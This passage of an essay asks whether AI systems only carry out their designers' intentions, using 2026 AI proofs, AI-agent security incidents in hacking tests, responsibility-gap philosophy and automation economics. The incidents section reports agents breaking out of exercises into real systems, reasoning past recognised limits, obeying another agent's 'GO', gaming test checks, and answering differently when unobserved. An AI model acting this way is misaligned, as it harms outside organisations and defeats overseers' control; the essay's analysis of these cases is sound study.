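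On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that constructs an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. The construction starts with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that send every point to zero when applied enough times. It extends them to larger and larger spaces, and the limit is the desired operator. The paper then supposes that this operator has such a subspace and derives a contradiction.

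An internal research model found the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, then worked with Claude on the writing. At least one important idea came from a competitor. According to the paper, the model was working on the problem on November 5 when it read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October. OpenAI's result concerned a weaker property, since an operator can have it and still leave some subspace invariant. OpenAI's construction kept the blocks of its operator apart, while Claude's proof joins copies of a single block through small disturbances.

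Waves can come to a very sharp focus, as light does through a lens. In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that such extreme focusing cannot last, so waves are much less concentrated at a typical moment than when they are most sharply focused. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved this conjecture, called local smoothing, for waves in two dimensions in 2019. An OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and the next day had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. 杨 (2026) writes in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation.

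The result also settles other famous questions, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but according to the conjecture it must still have the same dimension as the space around it. Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case in 2025, and the 2026 proof covers all dimensions.

Another result in the same release is especially hard to reconcile with Lovelace's remark. OpenAI's system disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve a standard kind of logic puzzle in much less than exponential time. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true. Designers can hardly have deliberately built in a result if they, like almost everyone in the field, expected the opposite.

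Every proof, whether by a machine or a person, follows from axioms that people chose, so if machines only "follow analysis" for that reason, mathematicians do too. As Turing argued in reply to Lovelace, knowing a fact does not mean knowing everything that follows from it, and mathematicians get credit for working out what follows.

### What people contributed

People supplied much of the material in these proofs. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, and OpenAI (2026) gave an unusually full account of the disproof. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A cleverly scaled grid gives slightly more, and most experts thought that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed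 δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, *n*^0.014, does not reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody was likely to notice the improvement by drawing points.

The old grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these systems well but were surprised to see them used on a question about points in a plane. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said that the model had invented nothing "fundamentally new" and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

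In the same article, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had probably made little progress because they believed Erdős's conjecture. Experts who had set out to disprove it might have succeeded, so the evidence shows only that people had not found these solutions, often after decades of trying, and not that designers *could not* have found them. This still contradicts the idea that a machine can only return what people already know.

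Human groundwork was also important for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of these equations can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) called the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa the two great protagonists of the story because of the results they had built up over years. People also designed the search. *Headlines and inside stories* (Schneider, 2026) describes a system of some 10,000 AI agents that explored many approaches in parallel.

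At other times people contributed very little. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than 50 years. The conjecture says that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose a set of loops that uses each link exactly twice. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the people involved only had to tell the model not to give up. The model may not have found the proof without that instruction, but the instruction contains no mathematics.

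Lean can check that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. For the invariant subspace result, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) unpacked every definition and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces rather than only the more general Banach spaces, where the answer was already known. It also ran the proof through three separate checking programs. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since written an explanation of the construction for human readers.

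Understanding a result can take much longer than checking it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes the October manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were getting little insight from the Navier–Stokes solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom was more positive about the Erdős result. He asked whether it had taught people something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in 372 AI-generated papers OpenAI released in October, if and when they understand them.

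This delay is relevant to where the ideas came from. A teacher normally understands an idea before teaching it to a student, but the people who built these systems often had to study the output to learn what it contained.

### Did the designers intend the results by wanting a problem solver?

Someone who thinks that AI systems carry out their designers' intentions can accept all of this. OpenAI wanted a system that could solve hard problems, and it built one. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was a general-purpose model, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at that problem in particular. But OpenAI did give it a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research. It would be odd to call the success an accident, or to compare it with a model editing its own tests.

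That reply is right that the proofs served the designers' general aim, so they are not evidence that AI systems work against the people who build them. But it also implies that the designers' intentions were much less specific than what the system produced. Anthropic's researchers may have wanted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, but they could not have wanted this particular operator, because nobody knew that it existed. Before November they did not know whether to hope for a proof or a counterexample, and either would have satisfied them. Their aim therefore does not explain why the paper joins copies of one block with small disturbances, or even why its answer is "no".

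Having a general aim doesn't mean intending every result that follows from it. A person who founds a university so that professors can do research doesn't intend each discovery they later make. People sometimes praise founders as if they had, but the founding charter doesn't describe those discoveries.

OpenAI makes much the same distinction. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results from an internal version of Astra. The company estimated that finding all ten solutions used about $2,000 worth of computing at the prices it charged for its Sol model. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, but it attributes the mathematical arguments to its system and says that putting human names on them would misrepresent how they came about.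 The company can consistently be responsible for proofs it didn't think of, just as Quiggin would make a software company pay for a breach it never wanted.

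## When an AI system oversteps its task, whose intentions is it carrying out?

OpenAI could take responsibility for proofs it had not thought of partly because it had wanted proofs. The security incidents of summer 2026 are harder to judge because the companies say they did not want them to happen. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test went beyond their assigned exercises and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during similar tests, and in September it reported a fourth.

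People built these models, wrote the exercises and ran the tests. The dispute is over whether the models did anything that went beyond the design.

### The case that nothing exceeded the design

Many news reports described OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue". In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the artist Eryk Salvaggio calls them "off leash" instead, and lists the human decisions that led to the incident. OpenAI had turned off safety mechanisms to see how far the models could go. It set 898 exercises, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and gave the models no way to quit. It also ran them without monitoring.

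OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports much of this. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages, and 93% of the exercises they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. In later experiments, the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

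The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that, given the purpose of the test, getting round restrictions and breaking into servers are "exactly the kinds of things" such systems are designed to do. He says the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that people who don't specify the limits of what software may do should not be surprised when it tries every option that serves its goal. Computer scientists have known about this problem for decades. Desai names it after a 1983 film in which a computer plays a war game that could start a real nuclear war.

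Neither Salvaggio nor Newport claims that OpenAI wanted its models inside Hugging Face. Salvaggio says that nobody told them to go there. Newport writes that language models' plans are "often misaligned with our intentions", which is why programmers normally supervise them. His phrase "designed to do" refers to a kind of act, so it doesn't imply that the designers intended every instance. Salvaggio's image of the leash implies the same, since an owner who unclips a dog's leash gives up control over where the dog goes.

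Desai's point about unstated limits fits Anthropic's tests better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's prompts told Claude to find a piece of secret information and put no limits on where it could look. OpenAI had set up controls to isolate its models from the internet, which suggests it didn't want them to get online. Because the test involved breaking through barriers, a model could have mistaken those controls for part of the exercise. That might excuse the model's mistake, but OpenAI still didn't want the result.

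### Does it matter whether the machine has a mind?

Another objection is to describing AI systems in human terms. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli worries that such descriptions take attention away from AI companies. She quotes Associated Press guidance that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The guidance tells journalists to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Navaroli adds that when a young relative of hers worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi, it would have been absurd to say the child had escaped containment.

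This is sensible advice about wording, but neither it nor James Lewis's denial that machines have intent shows what the designers intended. Finding that out requires looking at what they asked for, what limits they set and how they reacted.

After Casey Newton wrote about the incident, a reader raised a version of the same objection, arguing that the only intent came from the prompt that started the models off. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees that talk of a model's values can excuse its makers too easily. But he says AI companies can be responsible for their models' behaviour without fully controlling it.

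### What the models' own records show

OpenAI says the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Because a company under investigation has an interest in saying this, the records of what the models did are more useful than its description of them.

The models write out their reasoning before they act. One agent's text described its action as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Salvaggio quotes another agent's text from a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR. That text also called the action "outside intended scope", but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

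These remarks make it hard to argue that the agents overstepped only because they lacked information about the limits of the task, though the remarks do not prove that the agents understood anything. Other agents produced similar text and stopped, including one that described the activity as "clearly unethical". The same designers wanted the same thing from all the agents, so the designers' intentions cannot explain why some stopped and others continued.

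In another case, an agent wrote that the task covered the exercise's target and not Hugging Face, and it paused. A second agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Lewis's view that a self-directing program ultimately carries out human instructions is hard to apply here, because no person gave or approved that instruction. People did set up the exercise and train the agents, but that supports only the causal reading of the claim about designers.

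The intrusion was reward hacking, but it did not raise the models' scores. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would accept. They continued because material they had found online described a stricter check that OpenAI's version of the test did not use. Training still helps to explain the behaviour, since OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had become more common during an earlier training run, which reinforced them.

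### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

Anthropic first judged its own incidents much as Newport judged OpenAI's. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, called them closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic concluded that the models "did what their evaluation asked", mostly while mistaken about where they were. On that account, the fault was like one of Lovelace's wrong cards, since people had given the machine false information and it had acted on it.

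In September, Anthropic withdrew this verdict and called the behaviour misaligned. It attributed the incidents to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and to "recklessness", meaning that they were willing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had based the July verdict on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the real internet as a simulation. It admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs.

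The strongest evidence came from re-running Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case. Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence it saw and restarted it from chosen points in the record. If a false belief had caused the attack, stronger signs that the surroundings were real should have made the attack less likely. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

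The researchers also showed the results of individual steps to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it was not in the middle of the task. When questioned about the incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Studies of its internal activity provided weak evidence in the same direction.

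The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the two shared a name and the test machine could reach it. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Better instructions might have prevented this incident, as Desai's argument implies.

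In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that an internal research model had stopped its attack on its own after concluding that the target was real. But in most of the re-runs, the same model continued the attack, and Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

Some of the July findings still hold. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they did, and it still believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents. The operational failure was real, but the false information that came with it does not explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic's assessment of its own model needs outside checking, and METR has agreed to investigate, though the company had little to gain by replacing a mild verdict with a harsher one.

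The September findings are also a reason to treat OpenAI's records with caution. If Claude's statements that it was in a simulation were a poor guide to its behaviour, an agent's statement that an action was out of scope may be too. Stronger evidence that OpenAI's models overstepped their task comes from the exercises they were given, the controls around them and the systems they entered.

### Intention, foresight and responsibility

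Much of this dispute comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether the behaviour matched the designers' intention, whether they could have foreseen it, and who is responsible for it.

| Did it match the intention? | Was it foreseeable? | Example | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A model breaks into the practice machine named in its exercise | The company, which asked for it |
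| Yes, in general | Not in detail | A model proves a theorem by a method nobody had thought of | The company can vouch for the proof without having devised it |
| No | Yes | A model leaves its test environment after staff have seen this happen before | The company, for not preventing it |
| No | No | A machine that keeps learning in use causes harm that no reasonable check would have predicted | Disputed |

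A person can hardly intend a particular act while having no idea that it might happen. Apart from that, the answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a company can be responsible for an act it didn't intend.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, want investigators to avoid the second of these mistakes. They fear that starting an inquiry from the model's behaviour will give the company a defence. They therefore reject the word "misaligned" and describe a model's outputs as simply the result of human processes and decisions.

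Their best evidence is the timeline of warnings before the intrusion into Hugging Face. On May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using internet access it was not supposed to have, and did not try to shut it down. After a monitoring alert on June 27, staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on July 5, the company made partial repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The intrusion began three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Newport cites a Financial Times report that some OpenAI staff were "unsurprised" by the incident.

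OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It adds that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. This may reduce those leaders' blame, but it hardly reduces the company's, because the company is responsible for passing such information on.

The timeline is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of incident, even if nobody could have predicted that it would involve Hugging Face. But it is not evidence that OpenAI intended the incident. Ignoring a warning is negligent only when the warning is about something one does not want. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore keep their whole case for holding the company accountable and still accept that the models' behaviour departed from what OpenAI intended.

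### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have discussed the case in the last row of the table since Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. The argument assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. An ordinary machine's manual transfers this control from the maker to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as described, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't.

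Occasionally neither is at fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The technician could not have prevented this, given the poor visibility and 20-minute signal delay, so society accepts the loss. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns from its own camera which ground is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that nobody gave the command. The programmer can say that the learning method was suitable and worked correctly, and that the decision depended on what the vehicle had recorded on Mars.

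The same problem can arise on Earth with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It might leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor and make them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias says programmers are turning from "coders", who control every detail, into creators of "software organisms". He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

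Samuel's checkers program already showed that a programmer need not choose what a learning machine settles on. Matthias concludes that the programmer is therefore not responsible for it, but this step is doubtful. The manufacturer can know that a lift which experiments will sometimes strand somebody, even if it cannot know that the lift will strand this executive on this day, and it can limit how long anyone waits. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it guarantees nothing about a particular machine. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as probabilities. A restaurant that leaves its chicken out overnight is responsible for the risk to its customers, even though it cannot know which of them will fall ill, or whether any will.

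A standard account of responsibility, which Goetze (2022) sets out in *Mind the Gap*, supports this reply. To be responsible for an outcome, people must have had some control over it, and they must have known, or should have known, that it would or could follow from what they did. Builders therefore remain responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen, including unlikely ones. Goetze thinks a problem remains, because large teams build these systems and many other people's actions come between the teams' work and the harm. He proposes that computing professionals have a duty to *take* responsibility for what their systems do, even where they do not deserve blame, because of their special connection to those systems.

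In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that some of these harms are blameless accidents, and that where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is a "control gap", in which a machine has less control over what it does than is needed to keep the risk morally acceptable.

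Kiener (2024) goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that too many people are responsible rather than too few. He uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own, without intending the death or being able to foresee it. It would still be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive on. Kiener argues that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, by explaining what happened, acknowledging their part and perhaps apologising. If the lorry drives itself, the people who might have to answer include its software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users.

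Kiener's standard is easier to meet than one for blame or punishment, since careful people can satisfy it by giving an honest account. But when dozens of people owe an answer, each can wait for the others to give it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) calls this kind of difficulty an "epistemic responsibility gap". The term refers to a case in which it is hard to identify who is to blame, not one in which nobody is to blame.

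By these standards, OpenAI's incident is a poor example of Matthias's gap. The first agent to get round its restrictions may have surprised everyone, but once staff had seen it happen, the company could no longer treat later cases as unforeseeable. Anthropic can more plausibly say it was surprised, since its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. But it had reported milder forms of the same behaviour. It also says that checking the internet connections beforehand would have helped to expose the fault, and it could have made that check without predicting what Claude would do.

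California law already separates some of these questions. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves in a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The section does not address whether anyone intended the harm, and defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

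On September 29, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which roughly means that they suspected the truth and avoided finding out. Neither allegation requires that OpenAI wanted its models to enter Hugging Face. The group wants a court order against future intrusions, which its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes would push the industry to change how it develops models. The outcome is uncertain, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

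## What makes a task automatable?

The claim that automation is limited to automatable tasks is a tautology if "automatable" only means "able to be automated". The claim that AI systems only carry out their designers' intentions is likewise impossible to refute if everything a system does counts as its designers' intention.

The claim that automation is limited to automatable tasks is informative only if "automatable" has a criterion that people can check before anyone has automated the task. A lift's weight limit works this way. Movers can weigh a piano before they push it in, and if the lift carries a piano heavier than the limit, the limit was wrong.

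### The routine-task hypothesis

The best-known criterion in economics comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They wanted to explain why industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates, and they started from what computers do. They compared computers to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions on punched cards and inspired Babbage's Analytical Engine. They argued that computers, like the loom, still carry out stored instructions that fix in advance what the machine will do in every case.

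They concluded that computers replace people in "routine" tasks, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, because these tasks can be done by following explicit rules. In "nonroutine" tasks that involve solving problems or communicating, computers make people more productive instead, as when a quick search of the literature improves a lawyer's research. They also counted some tasks that people don't find difficult as nonroutine, such as driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

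Their definition is nearly circular. They call a task routine if machines can do it by following "explicit programmed rules", and they thought computers could do almost nothing else. But they also gave a test that doesn't depend on machines, whether people understand the procedure well enough to write it down. Their hypothesis could also have been proved wrong, because they checked its predictions against the US government's descriptions of what each occupation requires. From the 1970s, American work shifted from routine to nonroutine tasks, mainly in the industries that were computerising fastest. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the shifts were small.

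### The hidden premise

The test rests on Polanyi's remark that people can know more than they can tell. In 2014 Autor named the resulting limit on automation "Polanyi's paradox". The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, points out that it is a constraint rather than a paradox. A person can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how, and this involves no contradiction.

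Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, takes the argument apart. It has four steps:

1. A machine can do a task only by following explicit rules.
2. Those rules must come from a person's account of how people do the task.
3. For many tasks, nobody can give such an account.
4. Machines therefore cannot do those tasks.

The 2003 paper's argument depends on the second step, but the paper does not state it. Susskind finds it in Autor's 2014 version, which says that a programmer must fully understand the steps of a task and then write a program that makes the machine simulate them. A footnote in the 2003 paper even counts against the second step. In it, Autor and his co-authors called it a fallacy to assume that a computer must reproduce everything a person does, since cash machines had taken over much of bank tellers' work without verifying signatures or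 making polite conversation.

The conclusion does not follow without the second step, because someone may find another way to do the task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by evaluating 200 million possible moves a second. Strong players cannot fully explain how they recognise a promising move, and Deep Blue's programmers did not need them to. People wrote Deep Blue's search procedure, much as Samuel wrote the one for his checkers program, so the second step was false even for hand-written programs. Machine learning weakened the argument further by removing the need for anyone to write the rules.

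How much this damages the hypothesis depends on how strongly one reads it. On a weak reading, machines are better at routine tasks than at nonroutine ones. On a strong reading, they cannot do nonroutine tasks at all. Susskind thinks most of the formal models, including the original one, use the strong reading, but Autor and colleagues wrote that theirs required only the weak one. They also described the need for explicit instructions as a constraint "at present" and mentioned that neural networks were under development. Their claim was therefore about the computers of their time. It became a lasting limit only when others dropped that qualification, as DeLong did when he wrote that robots cannot do what humans cannot tell them to do.

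### People's rules or different ones?

By the mid-2010s, machines could read handwriting and carmakers were developing driverless cars, so economists had to explain how machines were doing nonroutine tasks. Autor argued that machine learning recovers the rules people follow but cannot state. Susskind quotes a similar account of software that predicts court decisions. A judge may be unable to say how they reach a decision, but the software can express the process as a mathematical combination of features of the case. On this view, the task was more routine than it had seemed.

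Susskind's own explanation is that a machine may follow rules that no person follows, even tacitly. One of his examples is a system that matched dermatologists at judging from a photograph whether a patch of skin was cancerous. It drew on 129,450 past cases, more than a doctor could review in a lifetime. Another is Google's early driverless car, which Autor himself likened to a train running on invisible tracks. It steered by comparing its sensor readings with a carefully prepared map of every road, sign and signal.

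The two explanations can both be true, even of one system. The skin-cancer system learned from diagnoses people supplied, but nobody told it what to look for. Autor's explanation does not fit Deep Blue, but it fits language models fairly well, since they learn from text people wrote and may pick up many unstated habits of judgement from it.

Matching people's answers is also weak evidence that a machine has recovered their rules. As in the model with two weights, many different policies can fit the same examples. Software that predicts all of a judge's past decisions might rely on features the judge never considered. Susskind adds that the newest systems are opaque, so it may be impossible to verify that their rules resemble a person's.

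Autor's explanation also makes the hypothesis impossible to test. If every nonroutine task that a machine learns to do is said to have been routine all along, nothing a machine does could count against the hypothesis. In 2003, the test of whether a task was routine was whether people could write down how they did it. People could not write down how they recognise a scrawled 7, yet machines now read cheques. If the task is called routine for that reason, the test becomes whether machines can do it, and the claim is a tautology again.

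People can also change the task to suit the machine. According to IEET's article, Autor treated this as a second way around Polanyi's paradox, alongside machine learning. Amazon's Kiva robots, for example, could not pick items off warehouse shelves, so they carried whole shelving units across a flat floor to people who did the picking. Autor took such examples as signs of the machines' limits. Danaher replies that a machine does not have to resemble a worker to replace one. For instance, a swarm of drones could paint a house by spraying its walls, with no need for a ladder or brush. He also points out that engineers can combine the two methods by simplifying a workplace and then training machines on data from it. If so, examining a task as people now do it is not enough, because whether a machine can do it depends partly on how people could change the workplace.

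### Is "routinisable" a criterion?

Susskind proposes asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that someone can compose a routine that lets a machine do it, even if people do it differently. He hypothesises that machines replace workers in routinisable tasks and complement them in the others, and that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time. The older hypothesis is a special case of his, in which the machine's rules have to resemble a person's.

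This comes very close to the tautology that only automatable tasks can be automated. If "routinisable" means that some routine would let a machine do the task, it is just another word for "automatable". Allowing the set of routinisable tasks to change makes the hypothesis even harder to refute, because a task that no machine can do today but one does tomorrow counts as having joined the set.

One defence of the hypothesis is that a machine may be able to do people's work without replacing them. The first half, that machines replace workers in the tasks they can do, is then a real claim, but it is false wherever people are cheaper than the machine. The second half, that machines complement workers in everything else, is also a real claim, but there is evidence against it. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) describes how computers pushed people out of office and factory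 jobs and into competing for cleaning and food service work, which computers could not do. This held down wages that were already low.

Susskind also writes about "features" that make a task more or less routinisable. A list of those features would be a proper criterion, but he does not provide one. He does establish that people's inability to explain how they do a task is at most one sign that it will be hard for a machine.

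### Criteria for machine learning

Other researchers did propose features that make a task automatable. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng offered a rule of thumb, quoted by Susskind, that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the future. Susskind takes this to mean that tasks requiring tacit knowledge are *more* open to automation, the opposite of the older view. But quick tasks don't always require tacit knowledge. Many adults can answer 7 × 8 in under a second and also explain the answer. Ng's rule also puts no limit on automation, because it doesn't rule out automating tasks that take people much longer.

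The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published a fuller list in the journal *Science* in 2017. They named eight properties that make a task suitable for machine learning. Language models have since changed the importance of most of them:

| Property of a suitable task (2017) | The position with language models |
|---|---|
| It has well-defined inputs and outputs | A request in ordinary words is often enough |
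| Large digital collections of examples exist or can be created | General training often takes the place of examples of the particular task |
| It has clear goals and gives clear feedback | This still matters, especially for reinforcement learning |
| It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge | Models have proved research conjectures |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | Models can write explanations, but these may not show what produced the decision |
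| Some error is tolerable | This still matters, unless something can catch the errors, as Lean does in proofs |
| What the system has to learn does not change quickly | Users can supply new information with the request |
| It needs no special dexterity or mobility | Language models alone have changed this little |

The list described supervised learning well, when developers usually trained a separate system for each task. A language model acquires much of its ability before anyone has a particular task in mind, so the requirement for a large set of examples now matters much less. The limit on reasoning is the most outdated item. In 2017 it would have excluded the proofs of 2026 and the decoding of Marmont's letter, which drew on several kinds of expertise.

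The list went out of date, which counts in its favour as a criterion. Anyone could check a task against it in advance, so later events could show where it was wrong. But applying it was difficult. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Daniel Rock used a version of these criteria in 2018 to score thousands of tasks. Among the tasks that scored highly for image data, other researchers found several with no obvious use for computer vision, including "Analyze market conditions or trends".

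By 2024, Autor no longer treated tacit knowledge as the barrier to automation. In the same article, he writes that AI's strengths are "precisely the inverse" of those of earlier computers, which followed rules almost flawlessly but could not master tacit knowledge. AI is unreliable with facts and numbers but good at learning tacit knowledge from examples, and it acquires capabilities that nobody explicitly engineered. "Inverse" now looks too strong, since models also write programs and produce proofs that pass a computer's check of every step.

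Autor expected AI mainly to advise and coach people on decisions, though he presented the benefits to workers as attainable rather than as a forecast. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later paper, from 2025, in which he and Neil Thompson argue that the effect on wages depends on which tasks machines take. If machines take the simple parts of an occupation, the remaining work requires more expertise and pays better, but employs fewer people. Taking the expert parts has the opposite effects.

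### In principle, in practice and at a worthwhile cost

None of these criteria includes whether automation would be worth paying for. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters with the example of a small bakery. Bakers check their ingredients for spoilage, and a camera with suitable software could in theory do this instead.

| Sense of "automatable" | What has to be true | Checking ingredients at a small bakery |
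|---|---|---|
| In principle | Some possible machine could do the task | Yes, since spoiled food often looks different |
| With present technique | Engineers could build such a machine now | Probably, with enough pictures of good and bad ingredients |
| At a worthwhile cost | The machine would cost less than the people it replaces | No |

A task can be automatable in one of the three senses but not in another, so people who disagree about whether it is automatable may only be using the word differently. Arguments that some tasks are impossible for any machine concern the first sense, while the routine-task hypothesis, as originally worded, concerned the second.

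The bakery's answer in the third row comes from comparing the cost of bakers' time with the cost of a vision system. Based on government data, checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year spend about $14,000 worth of time on it annually. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that the engineering for a typical vision system costs $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year to maintain, or about $3 million over the five years they expect a system to last. Each baker's checking is worth $14,400 over the same period, so a firm would need about 207 bakers to break even, leaving aside interest and the cost of data and computing.

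Svanberg and colleagues call this point the minimum viable scale. They also priced a "bare-bones" system, with free data and computing and only a small engineering team, at $165,000 plus $122,840 a year. Even that system would be viable only with at least about 54 bakers. A large chain might therefore automate a task that a small bakery with access to the same technology leaves to people.

### How much visual work is worth automating?

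To apply this reasoning to the whole US economy, Svanberg and colleagues selected 420 tasks that computer vision might do from a government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be. They used the answers to estimate the cost of an equally accurate system, and compared this with the pay it would save.

"Beyond AI Exposure" finds that 36% of jobs in American businesses outside farming include at least one task that computer vision might do, but only 8% include one that would be worth automating. Measured by pay, 23% of visual work would be worth automating. Visual work accounts for only 1.6% of all pay, so the part worth automating accounts for about 0.4% of all pay.

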